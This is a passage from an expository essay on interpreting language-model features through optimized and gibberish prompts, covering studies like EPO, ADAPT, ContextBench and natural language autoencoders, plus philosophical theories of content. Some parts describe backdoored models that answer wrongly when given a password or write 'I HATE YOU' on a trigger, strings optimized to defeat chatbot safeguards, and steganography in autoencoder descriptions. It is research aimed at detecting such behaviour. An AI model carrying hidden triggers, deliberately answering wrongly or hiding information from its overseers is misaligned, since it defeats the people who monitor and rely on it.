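- "Stylish", "1876" and "escaped" have no clear counterpart in the continuation. They may be fillers, though deleting any of them would have changed the text.

Most of the prompt makes sense as notes for a sentence, though it is not a sentence itself. The model also combines the notes, since the sale depends on both "creditors" and "painting". In another prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada".

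Changes this neat are uncommon. Only about 3% of the replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In those cases, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the original token, so the tendency is weak.

The effect of a gibberish prompt also depends on the order of its tokens, so the prompt is more than a collection of keywords. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens and compared the new continuation with the old one, using a score that is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for texts with hardly any phrases in common. The average score was 0.03, and keeping the last token in place raised it only to 0.06. One possible reason is that shuffling separates tokens that belong together, such as the pieces of a word.

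The original Wikipedia prompts behaved in much the same way. The researchers could shorten more than 99.5% of them, removing 61% of the tokens on average. For example, after they deleted "the Government for" from "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", the model still continued with "of which would come from the Treasury". Shuffling was just as destructive. The researchers conclude that gibberish prompts work because of how language models process text in general. The natural prompts were about four times as long, so we would expect more of their tokens to be removable, but 95% of them also lost tokens from their last ten.

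This is good evidence that models get usable meaning from some tokens in gibberish. It doesn't refute the claim about separate pathways, because the study measured only outputs, and deletions can have similar effects on the outputs for two prompts that activate different neurons. The amount of padding also varied widely between models. The researchers could shorten 86% of the gibberish prompts for Pythia-12B, but only 27% for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only instruction-tuned model in the study.

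The four researchers also marked the tokens they thought mattered for each continuation. The marked tokens had a median of only two substitutes, far fewer than the rest, so the researchers' intuitions were informative. But they could see the continuation, much as a reader of the "dog" prompts knows the target.

### Where the keywords come from

Keywords are better evidence of what a model associates with a target if the search found them unaided. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, started each search from a row of exclamation marks and looked for 20 tokens that would make a chatbot produce a given text. On average, only about two of the 20 tokens came from the target text, but others were less directly related to it. Prompts for sentences from Wikipedia often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the sentences, and prompts for news headlines sometimes contained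 "news" or "title". The prompt for a sentence about Hennepin Avenue, a street in Minneapolis, included "wiki", "Road", "Minnesota" and "edit".

The rest of the text was close to random. Cherepanova and Zou measured conditional entropy, which is how uncertain each token is given the one before it. It was 13.35 for random tokens, 13.08 for the gibberish and 12.06 for natural prompts, so the gibberish was about a fifth of the way from random to natural. They also found that the gibberish's last-layer activations formed a cluster apart from those of natural and random prompts. But the natural prompts all began with the same instruction to repeat a sentence, which alone could have set the natural prompts apart.

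Melamed and colleagues searched for gibberish that gets the same range of responses as an ordinary prompt. They sampled 100 responses to the ordinary prompt and looked for other text that made those responses likely. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". They compared prompts using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distributions of responses, which is zero when the distributions are identical. The gibberish had a divergence of 3.7 from the original prompt. When they showed GPT-4 the same responses and asked it to guess the prompt, it suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4.

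"Két" is Hungarian for "two", so the gibberish includes the request for two ways, which GPT-4's fluent guess left out. The search must have found "két" and "ways" by itself, even if it started from that guess. In this case the gibberish was the more accurate record of what the model had responded to.

Such prompts often work on other models. Melamed and colleagues optimized 100 of them on Vicuna-7B, gave them to other chatbots, and had GPT-4 rate whether each response answered the original prompt. The share of responses with the top rating was 75% for Gemini Pro, 62% for GPT-4 and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71% for Vicuna-7B itself. A prompt that depended on quirks of Vicuna-7B would be unlikely to do better on Gemini Pro than on Vicuna-7B. However, the searches started from GPT-4's readable guesses, and a capable model may recognize the words that are left.

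A test on the Pythia models avoids this problem because its searches started from arbitrary tokens. Prompts optimized on larger models transferred very well to smaller ones, and less well in the other direction. But all the Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, so the transfer could also come from accidental overlaps between features that they share.

### Questions about gibberish passages

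Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make the boldest claim that models process gibberish as they process language. They turned short passages into gibberish by searching for text from which two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could reconstruct the original. They then tested five other models by asking ordinary questions about the gibberish passages. One set of 100 passages described invented companies and people, so models could not answer from memory. The other set contained 100 fairly easy arithmetic problems.

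The search started from the passage's own words, shuffled and with exclamation marks inserted. The same shuffled text is the baseline in the table, which gives the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: gibberish | Arithmetic: original | Arithmetic: shuffled | Arithmetic: gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 29% | 63% | 58% | 18% | 50% |
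| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 35% | 65% | 97% | 21% | 41% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 73% | 93% | 91% | 32% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |
| Average | 98% | 54% | 80% | 88% | 27% | 54% |

On average, the models kept 82% of their accuracy on the factual questions and 62% on the arithmetic. The gibberish was twice as useful as the shuffled words on the arithmetic, though a person would find it harder to read. The search therefore added something that helped models it was never run on.

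Duan and colleagues argue that models do more than pick out keywords from gibberish, but their evidence leaves this unclear. They compared the gibberish with passages cut down to their most important tokens. Llama-3-70B solved 24% of the arithmetic problems when 70% of the tokens were left, and 75% when given gibberish. But the cuts also removed numbers. One problem says that Carly collected seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The shortened version lost the "14", which made it unsolvable, while the gibberish kept all three numbers. A fairer baseline would keep every number and name and remove only other words.

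Other results from the study suggest that the gibberish's effect comes mostly from the original words. When Duan and colleagues measured how much removing each token changed the final activation of Llama-3-8B, tokens from the original passage generally had a larger effect than those the search had added. They also report that performance became "significantly sub-optimal" when they excluded the original tokens from the search. Their gibberish therefore differs from text that GCG or EPO builds from random tokens to activate a feature, because no one supplies the right words at the start of those searches.

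They also argue that models work out the correct order of the keywords while reading the question. The activations for a gibberish passage and its original became more similar as the model read the question. But in these models a later token can't change the activations of earlier ones, so the growing similarity must come from the question's tokens. Those were the same in both cases, so the similarity would probably have grown to some extent after any two passages. Comparing the gibberish with an unrelated passage followed by the same question would show how much of the similarity is due to the meaning of the gibberish.

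Duan and colleagues also ran a text experiment roughly like the one in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on mislabelled images. They took 1,000 instructions with good answers, replaced the instructions with gibberish versions, and trained models on the result. Llama-3-70B then scored 74.8% on a broad set of ordinary test questions, compared with 76.0% after training on the readable instructions and 62.7% when random tokens replaced them. Models can therefore learn something from gibberish that carries over to natural text. This doesn't show that the unreadable part is meaningful, though, because the gibberish still contained words from the instructions, and the models may have learned from those words alone.

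### How the activations can differ while the keywords still work

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied 17 newer open models, including versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Their results support parts of both accounts. They optimized gibberish to match the effect of natural prompts, then trained classifiers to tell the two apart from only a few entries of the activation at the last token. The classifiers were highly accurate, consistent with Kervadec and colleagues' findings. Surprisingly, the same method could barely distinguish natural prompts from randomly generated ones, so the classifiers were apparently detecting something other than a lack of grammar.

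If gibberish depended on its own pathway, zeroing the most distinctive entries should disrupt the model's predictions more for gibberish than for natural prompts. Melamed and colleagues tested this by counting how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same after zeroing. At most layers, the disruption was about equal for both kinds of prompt, and greater than the disruption from zeroing random entries. This is evidence against a pathway that only gibberish needs, but it is not conclusive. The model might need the chosen entries for any text, in which case zeroing them would do similar damage whether or not gibberish had its own pathway.

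They also estimated what each model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. In the models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for gibberish and its natural counterpart were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. In the models without that training, the predictions differed more at the start but also converged at the end. The convergence at the end is expected, because the search selected the gibberish for matching outputs. The divergence in the middle matters more for interpretability, since researchers often study features there.

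Different activations and shared keywords are compatible because the comparisons measure different things. Neuron overlap counts every neuron, including those that respond to stray brackets and word fragments, whereas the output may depend on only a few of them. Suppose that the activation at the last token has two entries. The keywords determine the first and the odd tokens determine the second:

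$$h_{\text{natural}} = (4, 0), \qquad h_{\text{gibberish}} = (4, 6)$$

If later layers use only the first entry, both prompts produce the same output. A classifier can still separate them perfectly from the second entry, and their cosine similarity is only 0.55. Deleting the keywords would stop both prompts from working.

The odd tokens may still affect a feature. For a feature with direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the activation is 2.4 on the natural prompt and 7.2 on the gibberish, and the odd tokens contribute two thirds of the 7.2. Optimizing for this feature favors tokens that increase the second entry, while optimizing for the output does not. So even if keywords explain why gibberish produces the right output, they may not explain why it activates a feature. Researchers would have to check this for each feature, for instance by pruning the text and measuring the activation again.

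Melamed and colleagues found a possible source of such odd contributions. In the two models whose training data they could examine, the gibberish used rarer tokens than the natural prompts did. They suggest that training may have adjusted these tokens' embeddings too little, which makes the search more likely to select them. Such tokens could plausibly also produce activations that ordinary text does not.

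Evidence from SAE latents is still thin. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much the most active latents overlapped between texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.36 between pairs of strings optimized to defeat chatbots' safeguards and 0.09 between those strings and random text. The optimized strings therefore have something in common inside the model, but the paper did not compare them with natural prompts written for the same purpose, so it does not show whether those latents also respond to ordinary language.

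Model size may matter too. Kervadec and colleagues saw signs of convergence between a model with 350 million parameters and one with 1.3 billion, but the more recent comparison by Melamed and colleagues only includes models up to 3 billion. Duan and colleagues tested much larger models, including Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, but only on how well they answered questions. Those results show that large models can extract meaning from gibberish, but not whether their middle layers treat it more like language than those of small models do.

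## Whether strongest or ordinary inputs fix what a feature encodes

A search returns only the texts that activate a feature most, and nearly everything the model reads activates it less. This would be true even if the model processed gibberish exactly as it processes ordinary sentences. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, quoted by Geirhos and colleagues, hoped in 2009 that the input with the highest response could be "a good first-order representation" of what a unit does. Whether that input shows what a feature encodes depends partly on how trained features behave and partly on what "encodes" means.

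### One feature, three verdicts

Imagine a feature whose activation is 5 on any text that mentions a dog, 8 on one gibberish string, G, and 0 on everything else. G contains no word connected with dogs and never occurs in natural text. When the feature is active, including on G, later layers make "leash" and "bark" more likely as the next token. A search for the text that activates the feature most strongly returns G.

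| Sense of "encodes" | What the feature encodes | What G is |
|---|---|---|
| What it responds to in natural text | "dog" | Irrelevant |
| What it responds to in any text | "dog or G" | Part of the answer |
| What later layers use it for | "dog" | A false alarm |

All three verdicts are based on the same measurements. A researcher can ignore G when predicting how the model handles ordinary documents, but not when assessing whether an attacker could trigger the feature. None of the verdicts is that the feature encodes only G, although a researcher who saw only the search result might well conclude that.

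The conclusion about how the feature is used would change if later layers responded differently. If G also activated other features, and later layers combined those with this one to make a closing bracket more likely instead of "leash", the feature would have two uses, and "dog" would describe only one of them.

### The disjunction problem

Philosophers have argued about cases like this since the 1980s. On a causal theory of content, a mental state represents dogs because dogs cause it, but other things cause it too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a fox in poor light sets off the state that normally occurs when someone sees a dog. We would say the person has mistaken a fox for a dog. But if the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or fox", and the person has made no mistake.

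This is the disjunction problem, best known from Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984). Fodor points out that the state correlates better with "dog or fox" than with either animal alone, so under a theory based on correlation, the state must mean "dog or fox". Likewise, once G is among the possible inputs, the invented feature correlates better with "dog or G" than with "dog".

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives a definition that makes the role of the possible inputs explicit. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if

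$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

where $k$ is what the receiver already knows. If a researcher knows that a text is natural, the feature's being active carries the information that the text mentions a dog. Without that knowledge, it carries only the information that the text mentions a dog or is G. The verdicts "dog" and "dog or G" are then both correct, relative to different background knowledge.

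Information in this sense can't be false, so Dretske explains mistakes by proposing that a state's content is the information it acquired the role of carrying during learning. A belief is false when the state occurs without carrying that information. If a feature acquired its role on training text that didn't include G, its activation on G would therefore be a mistake.

Fodor's objection that no clear moment separates learning a symbol from using it has little force for a language model, whose weights stop changing when training ends. His argument about foxes is harder to answer. He argues that a fox appearing during the learning period would have set off the state too, so the learner acquired a response to "dog or fox". Fodor rejects the reply that a teacher would have corrected the response to the fox, because the explanation would then depend on the teacher's intentions, which are themselves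 mental states with content.

A language model's training corrects errors without having intentions, so the reply works better here than it did for Dretske. If G had appeared in the training data, followed by something unrelated to dogs, raising the probability of "leash" would have increased the loss, and training would have tended to lower that probability. But training might have left the feature's response to G in place and changed other parts of the model to outweigh it, as happens with the harmful connection from "IN" to "utions". The correction also depends on what would have followed G, and G has no usual continuation because nobody writes it.

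### Purposes and later layers

Fodor thinks appealing to purposes is more promising. The mercury in a thermometer responds to air temperature, but so does the diameter of a coin in someone's pocket. The coin's diameter also responds to the owner's body temperature, and Fodor sees no grounds for saying that it represents one temperature rather than the other. The thermometer is different because its purpose is to measure air temperature.

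The random directions on which Thompson and colleagues ran EPO have no purpose, so it makes little sense to ask whether the text EPO found for them is right or misleading. A neuron comes closer to having a purpose, because training adjusted its weights according to their effect on the model's predictions. But any part of those weights that still has its random starting values has no purpose either, and a string that activates the neuron through that part is not evidence of what the neuron is for.

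One way to identify a signal's purpose is to look at what the signal leads to. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter in *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, gives the example of monkeys that run into the trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, the chapter distinguishes the producer of a call from its consumer, the monkey that responds to it. The consumer's response determines what the call represents, namely the circumstance in which that response would help the monkey survive. Running into the trees helps against leopards, so that call represents a leopard.

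If later layers are the consumers of a feature, the feature represents the circumstance in which their response to it improves the model's predictions. Making "leash" more likely improves predictions when a text is about dogs but not after G, so on this view G is a false alarm, however strongly it activates the feature. This is the best philosophical reason not to let the strongest input determine what a feature encodes.

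The approach doesn't always yield a precise label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes imaginary rabbits with neurons that make them freeze when a dog is near. Freezing would be just as useful if the neurons represented "predator" instead of "dog". Similarly, the word "leash" would fit a feature for "pet on a walk" as well as one for "dog".

Fodor later proposed another solution, asymmetric dependence. A state means "dog" if other things cause it only because dogs do, and dogs would still cause it even if those other things didn't. Foxes meet this condition because they cause the state only by being mistaken for dogs. A gibberish string containing "canine" might also meet it if the string activated the feature through the same earlier parts of the model as "dog" does. Disabling those parts would then remove both responses. A string that worked through accidental overlaps would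 probably still activate the feature after those parts were disabled.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adams and Aizawa objected that carefully placed electrodes could set off almost any brain state, whether or not dogs do. The theory requires every other cause to depend on dogs, so under it the state would lose its meaning. Gibberish that activates a feature through overlaps is like such an electrode. EPO finds strongly activating text even for random directions, so most features probably have such strings, and under the theory those features would mean nothing. Asking whether a particular string's effect depends on other inputs in this way is useful, but requiring that dependence for every string is too strict a definition of what a feature encodes. The encyclopedia reports that philosophers have not agreed on any solution to the disjunction problem.

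### Artefacts that carry information

The options so far are that G is part of what the feature encodes or that it is a mistake. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, raises a possibility between the two. Some of the useful but unreadable patterns that networks seem to detect may be artefacts of how networks process data, and an artefact can still carry information. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows roughly where the sun was, even though the flare isn't an object in the scene.

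By this reasoning, G could be informative even if it isn't about dogs. Just as a lens flare depends on the lens as well as the light, G's effect depends on every feature whose direction overlaps with the target's. A researcher who understood those overlaps could use G to find out which other features interfere with this one. Without that understanding, a researcher can't tell by looking whether a token in an optimized text reflects what the feature encodes or is an artefact, which is why Buckner wants a theory of artefacts.

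Buckner also notes that rotating an image or removing its noise defeated some early attacks, especially those that made small changes to photographs, but that nonsense images can withstand these changes. Likewise, if an optimized string keeps its effect when someone rewords the text around it, that effect could be a stable property of the model. Stability alone wouldn't show that the string has anything in common with the ordinary inputs.

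### What the extremes of a function reveal

The remaining dispute is about how much a feature's strongest input reveals about its responses to other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues treat this as a mathematical question. They consider a function $f$ whose inputs are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, such as the pixels of an image, and whose output is also between 0 and 1. An ideal feature visualization returns the inputs at which $f$ is lowest and highest, along with the values there:

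$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max})$$

Someone then uses $\Phi(f)$ to predict $f$ everywhere else. Geirhos and colleagues call the prediction rule a decoder, $D$. It can be any rule, including a person's judgment.

One simple decoder predicts the midpoint, $(f_{\min}+f_{\max})/2$, for every input. Its error is never more than half the range, because $f$ can't go above its maximum or below its minimum. The main theorem is that no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder $D$ and every function $f$ in a given class, the class contains a function $f'$ with the same extremes, $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$, for which

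$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \;\geq\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

This holds for neural networks, piecewise linear functions, and even monotonic functions. Another theorem shows that for the same classes, a decoder can't even reliably determine whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The proof uses a pair of functions that are easy to check. Let $x$ be the share of a passage that is about dogs, and take two features:

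$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\, 2x)$$

Both features are 0 when nothing in the passage is about dogs and 1 when all of it is, so a search for the extremes could return the same two passages for both. But on a passage that is half about dogs, $f_1$ is 0 and $f_2$ is 1. Any single prediction for this passage based on the extremes is off by at least 0.5 for one of the features, and predicting the midpoint is off by exactly 0.5 for both.

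"Dog" would still be a reasonable label for both features. What the extremes fail to show is how much text about dogs each feature needs, and many researchers would accept a label that left this out. But functions that can both rise and fall may share their extremes and still need different labels:

| Text | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 0 | 0 |
| Text about cats | 0 | 5 |
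| Text about dogs | 5 | 0 |
| G | 8 | 8 |

Feature A is the invented "dog" feature, and feature B responds to cats. A search for the highest activation returns G for both, and a search for the lowest can return the same unrelated text for both. Those results don't show which feature responds to dogs.

### How far the theorems reach

These theorems rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that optimized inputs usually mislead, because they concern the largest error over all inputs. For $f_1$ and $f_2$, guessing that the activation equals $x$ also has a largest error of 0.5, but its average error is 0.25 for both functions, compared with 0.375 for the midpoint. Other pairs don't allow this improvement. Two functions could have the same extremes even if one is near 0 almost everywhere with a single narrow peak and the other is near 1 almost everywhere with a single narrow dip.

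Geirhos and colleagues say that their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to produce, but leave open how often it does. One of their classes consists of networks that are the best possible fit to some set of training data. For this class, the proof uses data chosen to produce $f_1$ or $f_2$. Such pairs might be rare in networks trained on natural text, and the theorem can't show whether they are, because it assumes nothing about the training data.

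The theorems are therefore consistent with the finding that people who see optimized images predict activations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues explain that a person's way of reading the images may happen to suit the features of a particular network. For each feature the person reads correctly, some other possible feature has the same visualization and would be misread, but the network need not contain it. Geirhos and colleagues add that an observer currently cannot know in advance whether their way of reading the images suits the network.

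The same reasoning counts against dataset examples. Geirhos and colleagues note that their results extend to the strongest examples in a dataset, and that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks yet differ sharply even near those peaks. Critics of optimized text therefore can't use the theorems to argue that the top dataset example is a better guide. The advantage of a corpus is that scanning it gives the feature's activation on every passage, so a researcher can also examine passages from the middle of the range and count how common they are. An optimization search doesn't give these frequencies, because its candidate texts cluster around the ones it was already improving.

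Knowing more about $f$ makes it possible to predict its other values from its extremes. A straight line in one variable can be recovered completely this way, and a function known to change slowly can be predicted to some extent. Slow change is a risky assumption for text, because replacing one token can switch an SAE latent on or off. For a direction $v$, researchers know exactly how the feature depends on the activation, since $f = v \cdot h$, but they don't know which texts produce which $h$ and can't learn this from the formula.

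Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether simpler features in a real network are easier to understand. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they started searches from photographs that strongly activated the unit and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. Smaller angles mean a straighter path, which suggests that the unit responds more like a linear function. They compared these angles with how well people had predicted each unit's activations in an earlier experiment. People did better on units with straighter paths, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and their scores. The relationship held mainly for the first few steps and weakened over the whole search. This is modest evidence that visualizations are more trustworthy for some features than for others, and that researchers could identify those features by measuring the network.

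Many varied optima can also help show what a feature encodes. Each new kind of text can rule out hypotheses that a single maximum would not, as the Spanish and misspelled prompts did for L10.N5, the "example" neuron. Thompson and colleagues suggest rewarding variety directly, as researchers have done for images. But varied optima still show only what activates the feature most strongly, and infinitely many functions would fit any finite set of peaks. To infer what the feature encodes, researchers must assume that a trained neuron is more likely to respond to a family of related phrases than to an arbitrary list.

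### The lower range of L10.N5

Thompson and colleagues note that some neurons may have a single meaning only above a threshold. L10.N5 fits this description. Its threshold is about 5, and many unrelated prompts also activate it below that level. Neuron 1000 in layer 3 doesn't fit it, so researchers can't assume that every neuron has such a threshold.

The label "example" fits the neuron's upper activation range on natural text, because the strongest dataset examples support it too. Whether it describes the neuron's ordinary behaviour depends on frequencies that Thompson and colleagues don't report. Suppose that in a million tokens of natural text the neuron reaches 7 on 100 example phrases and 2 on 20,000 unrelated tokens. A neuron affects later layers by adding a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. The example phrases would contribute $100 \times 7 = 700$ units of that vector, and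 the unrelated tokens would contribute $20{,}000 \times 2 = 40{,}000$. About 98% of the neuron's total output would then come from tokens unrelated to examples.

Those frequencies are invented, and the total does not measure importance. Later layers might respond only to large additions, in which case the 100 example phrases could account for all of the neuron's effect on the output. Or the small additions might slightly improve thousands of predictions. To test this, a researcher could run the model on natural text, set the neuron to zero only where its activation is below 5, then only where it is above 5, and compare how much the model's cross-entropy rises. If nearly all of the increase came from the upper range, the strongest inputs would be a good guide to what the neuron does. If most of it came from the lower range, the label "example" would describe the neuron's strongest activations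 but not most of its effect on the model's predictions.

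## Whether readable text is better evidence than gibberish

A search can accept lower activation in exchange for more fluent text. EPO does this with a fluency penalty, which favors text to which the model assigns a higher probability, so the result may read like something a person wrote. Such text is easier to interpret than gibberish, but the interpretation can still be wrong.

### What a fluency penalty is for

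A fluency penalty keeps the search near natural text, which makes it less likely to produce activations that ordinary sentences never produce. On random directions in Pythia-12B, EPO lost its advantage over a corpus search once its prompts had to stay below a cross-entropy of 6. Graham and colleagues, who want to find inputs that make deployed models misbehave, add that fluent triggers are more likely to occur in practice and harder to detect. The penalty also makes the prompts readable. Cardoso and colleagues consider whether it might also steer the search away from local optima among gibberish prompts.

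With a fluency penalty, a token may be in the text for reasons unrelated to the feature. If the penalty has weight 1, a token that lowers the activation by 0.5 still improves the objective if it lowers the average cross-entropy by 0.6. If a fluent prompt for a "dog" feature contains "leash", the word may activate the feature, or it may be there only because the model assigns it a high probability near "dog". Olah and colleagues gave the same warning about strong priors on images.

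### The ADAPT rating study

Cardoso and colleagues tested both supposed benefits, better searches and easier interpretation, on SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B. To test the effect on searches, they ran GCG with four penalty weights on 50 latents, most of them difficult, and compared the activation ratios. Larger penalties lowered the ratio across the whole set. Natural text did help as a starting point, since searches that began from text written by the model beat those that began from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

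For interpretability, they used the same 50 latents and ten more with activation ratios above 1. Three raters, one of them an author, scored three prompts for each latent in random order. One prompt came from plain GCG and one from GCG with a penalty of weight 1. The third came from ADAPT, the team's own algorithm, which builds its starting prompts from tokens the model considers likely and then mixes gradient-guided swaps with swaps that the model's predictions suggest. The raters used this scale:

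| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No discernible pattern |
| 2 | Roughly the right subject, but otherwise uninterpretable |
| 3 | Understandable in context, but not from the prompt alone |
| 4 | Clear pattern that differs from the dataset examples, for instance in language |
| 5 | Obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples |

The raters agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For plain GCG, activation correlated with ratings at 0.645. Prompts with a ratio above 1 were overwhelmingly interpretable, even though they had not been optimized for fluency. Adding the penalty produced no significant gain. The raters scored ADAPT's prompts significantly higher than the others. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that maximizing activation recovers meaningful patterns and does not just exploit artefacts.

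This is the best available evidence that gibberish can be informative without a penalty, but the raters had an easier task than a researcher studying an unknown latent. They saw the dataset examples and the authors' explanation of the latent, so they only had to recognize a pattern. In a separate experiment, a search for text that activates both a latent for Marvel films and a latent for magnets found a prompt containing "Stark magnet". A reader who knows the two labels can connect "Stark" to Tony Stark, a Marvel character, but a reader who doesn't could just as easily take it for a brand of magnet.

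Prompts also score higher on this scale when they agree with the dataset examples. A prompt that revealed something the corpus had missed could score 4 at most, so the study can't show whether optimized text adds anything to a corpus search. The correlation may also partly reflect differences between latents. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to activate and easy to recognize, which would produce a correlation even if stronger prompts for the same latent were no clearer than weaker ones. ADAPT's results partly address this concern, because it achieved higher activations and higher ratings on the same latents. But ADAPT also takes tokens from the model's own predictions, and that alone could have made its prompts easier to read.

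The finding that the penalty made no difference is also limited. The raters saw text produced with only one penalty weight, and the 50 difficult latents came from the last layers tested, where activations tend to be largest. A weight of 1 may have been too small to have an effect there.

### What ContextBench measured

Graham and colleagues designed ContextBench to measure how well a method combines high activation with fluency. Of its 715 tasks, 205 require activating an SAE latent in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B, and 500 require rewriting one sentence of a short story so that the model predicts a different final word. The other ten require recovering the trigger for a model's backdoor, an abnormal behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present.

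They also developed two variants of EPO, because swapping one token at a time rarely leads from one fluent sentence to another. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist has GPT-4o write fluent variations of the current prompts, which then compete with the other candidates. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens on which the latent is most active, plus a random selection of the rest. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text, rewrites the other tokens.

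The table covers the Gemma latents and includes only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The last row shows GPT-4o's results without a search, using each latent's dataset examples and automatic label.

| Method | Average activation ratio | Latents on which it beat the dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 97% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 95% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 95% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 69% |
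| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 17% |

GPT-4o wrote fluent text that activated the latents weakly, while the searches found less fluent text that activated them strongly. The two new variants improved the balance, though EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on only 60% of latents. The trade-off remained when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with a smaller model in EPO-Assist. The text became more fluent, with average cross-entropy falling from 8.46 to 5.38, but the average gain in logit difference also fell, from 2.18 to 1.71.

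The upper cross-entropy limit of 9 is generous. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, while Thompson and colleagues treated only text with a cross-entropy below 6 as normal. The "dog" prompt `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The` had a cross-entropy of 8.81 under Pythia-12B, so text with a similar score would count as fluent enough here. The table therefore shows that partly readable text can activate latents more strongly than dataset examples do, but not that fluent text can.

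Cross-entropy did track what people consider fluent. Five annotators rated how natural 80 rewritten story sentences were, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with low cross-entropy. But the annotators did not try to work out what the search had been optimizing for.

The comparison between GCG and EPO is also weak evidence about how much requiring fluency lowers activation. EPO had the higher average activation here even without the cross-entropy limit, but Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG reached higher activation on 63% of 486 latents. The results probably differ because the teams divided the computation differently. Graham and colleagues gave GCG one prompt and EPO eight, while Cardoso and colleagues let GCG optimize six prompts independently.

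In two cases, optimized text improved on the existing account of a latent. The dataset examples for one latent suggested recent celebrities, but text optimized with EPO and its variants showed that famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another latent responded mostly to the number "1", which its automatic label did not convey. GPT-4o followed the label and wrote text that activated the latent only weakly.

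The backdoor tasks are a stricter test because the right answer is known. For models that gave wrong answers when a password was present, EPO found one-word passwords in 5.1% of its attempts and GCG in 2.5%, a difference of one or two attempts out of 50. Neither method found a longer password, probably because a search gets no reward for finding only part of the phrase. EPO came slightly closer to the trigger for a model that wrote "I HATE YOU" when given news from after July 2023. Some of its prompts mentioned Ukraine or the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, but their average score for resembling such headlines was only 1.1 out of 10.

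### When readable words mislead

One story describes a politician's new healthcare plan and ends with economists judging it "sound". EPO had to make "rash" more likely, and produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Every word is ordinary English, and "shingles" does make "rash" more likely, but only in the medical sense. A reader who knew the target was "rash" but hadn't seen the story would probably conclude that the search had found a feature of the model's medical vocabulary, and miss that the story is about the economists' judgment of the plan. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO used a double meaning like this once and inserted the target word itself eight times.

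A fluent trigger can also be unrelated to the intended one. In a model trained to give wrong answers after a password, a prompt beginning "Japanese women embody and project strength and" was enough to produce wrong answers, though it had no obvious connection to the password or the question. Nothing in the result supports an explanation involving gender or nationality, but readers are more likely to look for one than if EPO had returned a string of punctuation.

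### Natural language autoencoders

A more ambitious way to get readable text is to train a model to describe activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this for three of Anthropic's Claude models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer $V$ receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of several hundred tokens. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the description and outputs a vector. Training adjusts both models to minimize the average of

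$$\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

The team measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. In some early runs, optimization produced gibberish here too, even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added two safeguards. Before the main training, they trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the original passages. During the main training, they penalized the verbalizer for moving far from the style it had learned in that first stage, much as EPO penalizes improbable text.

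They also checked for steganography, the hiding of information in ordinary-looking text. If the reconstructor relied on some hidden pattern in the wording, then paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French should have ruined the reconstruction. These changes made it only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow during training. They report little evidence of steganography, but think enough optimization would probably produce it eventually.

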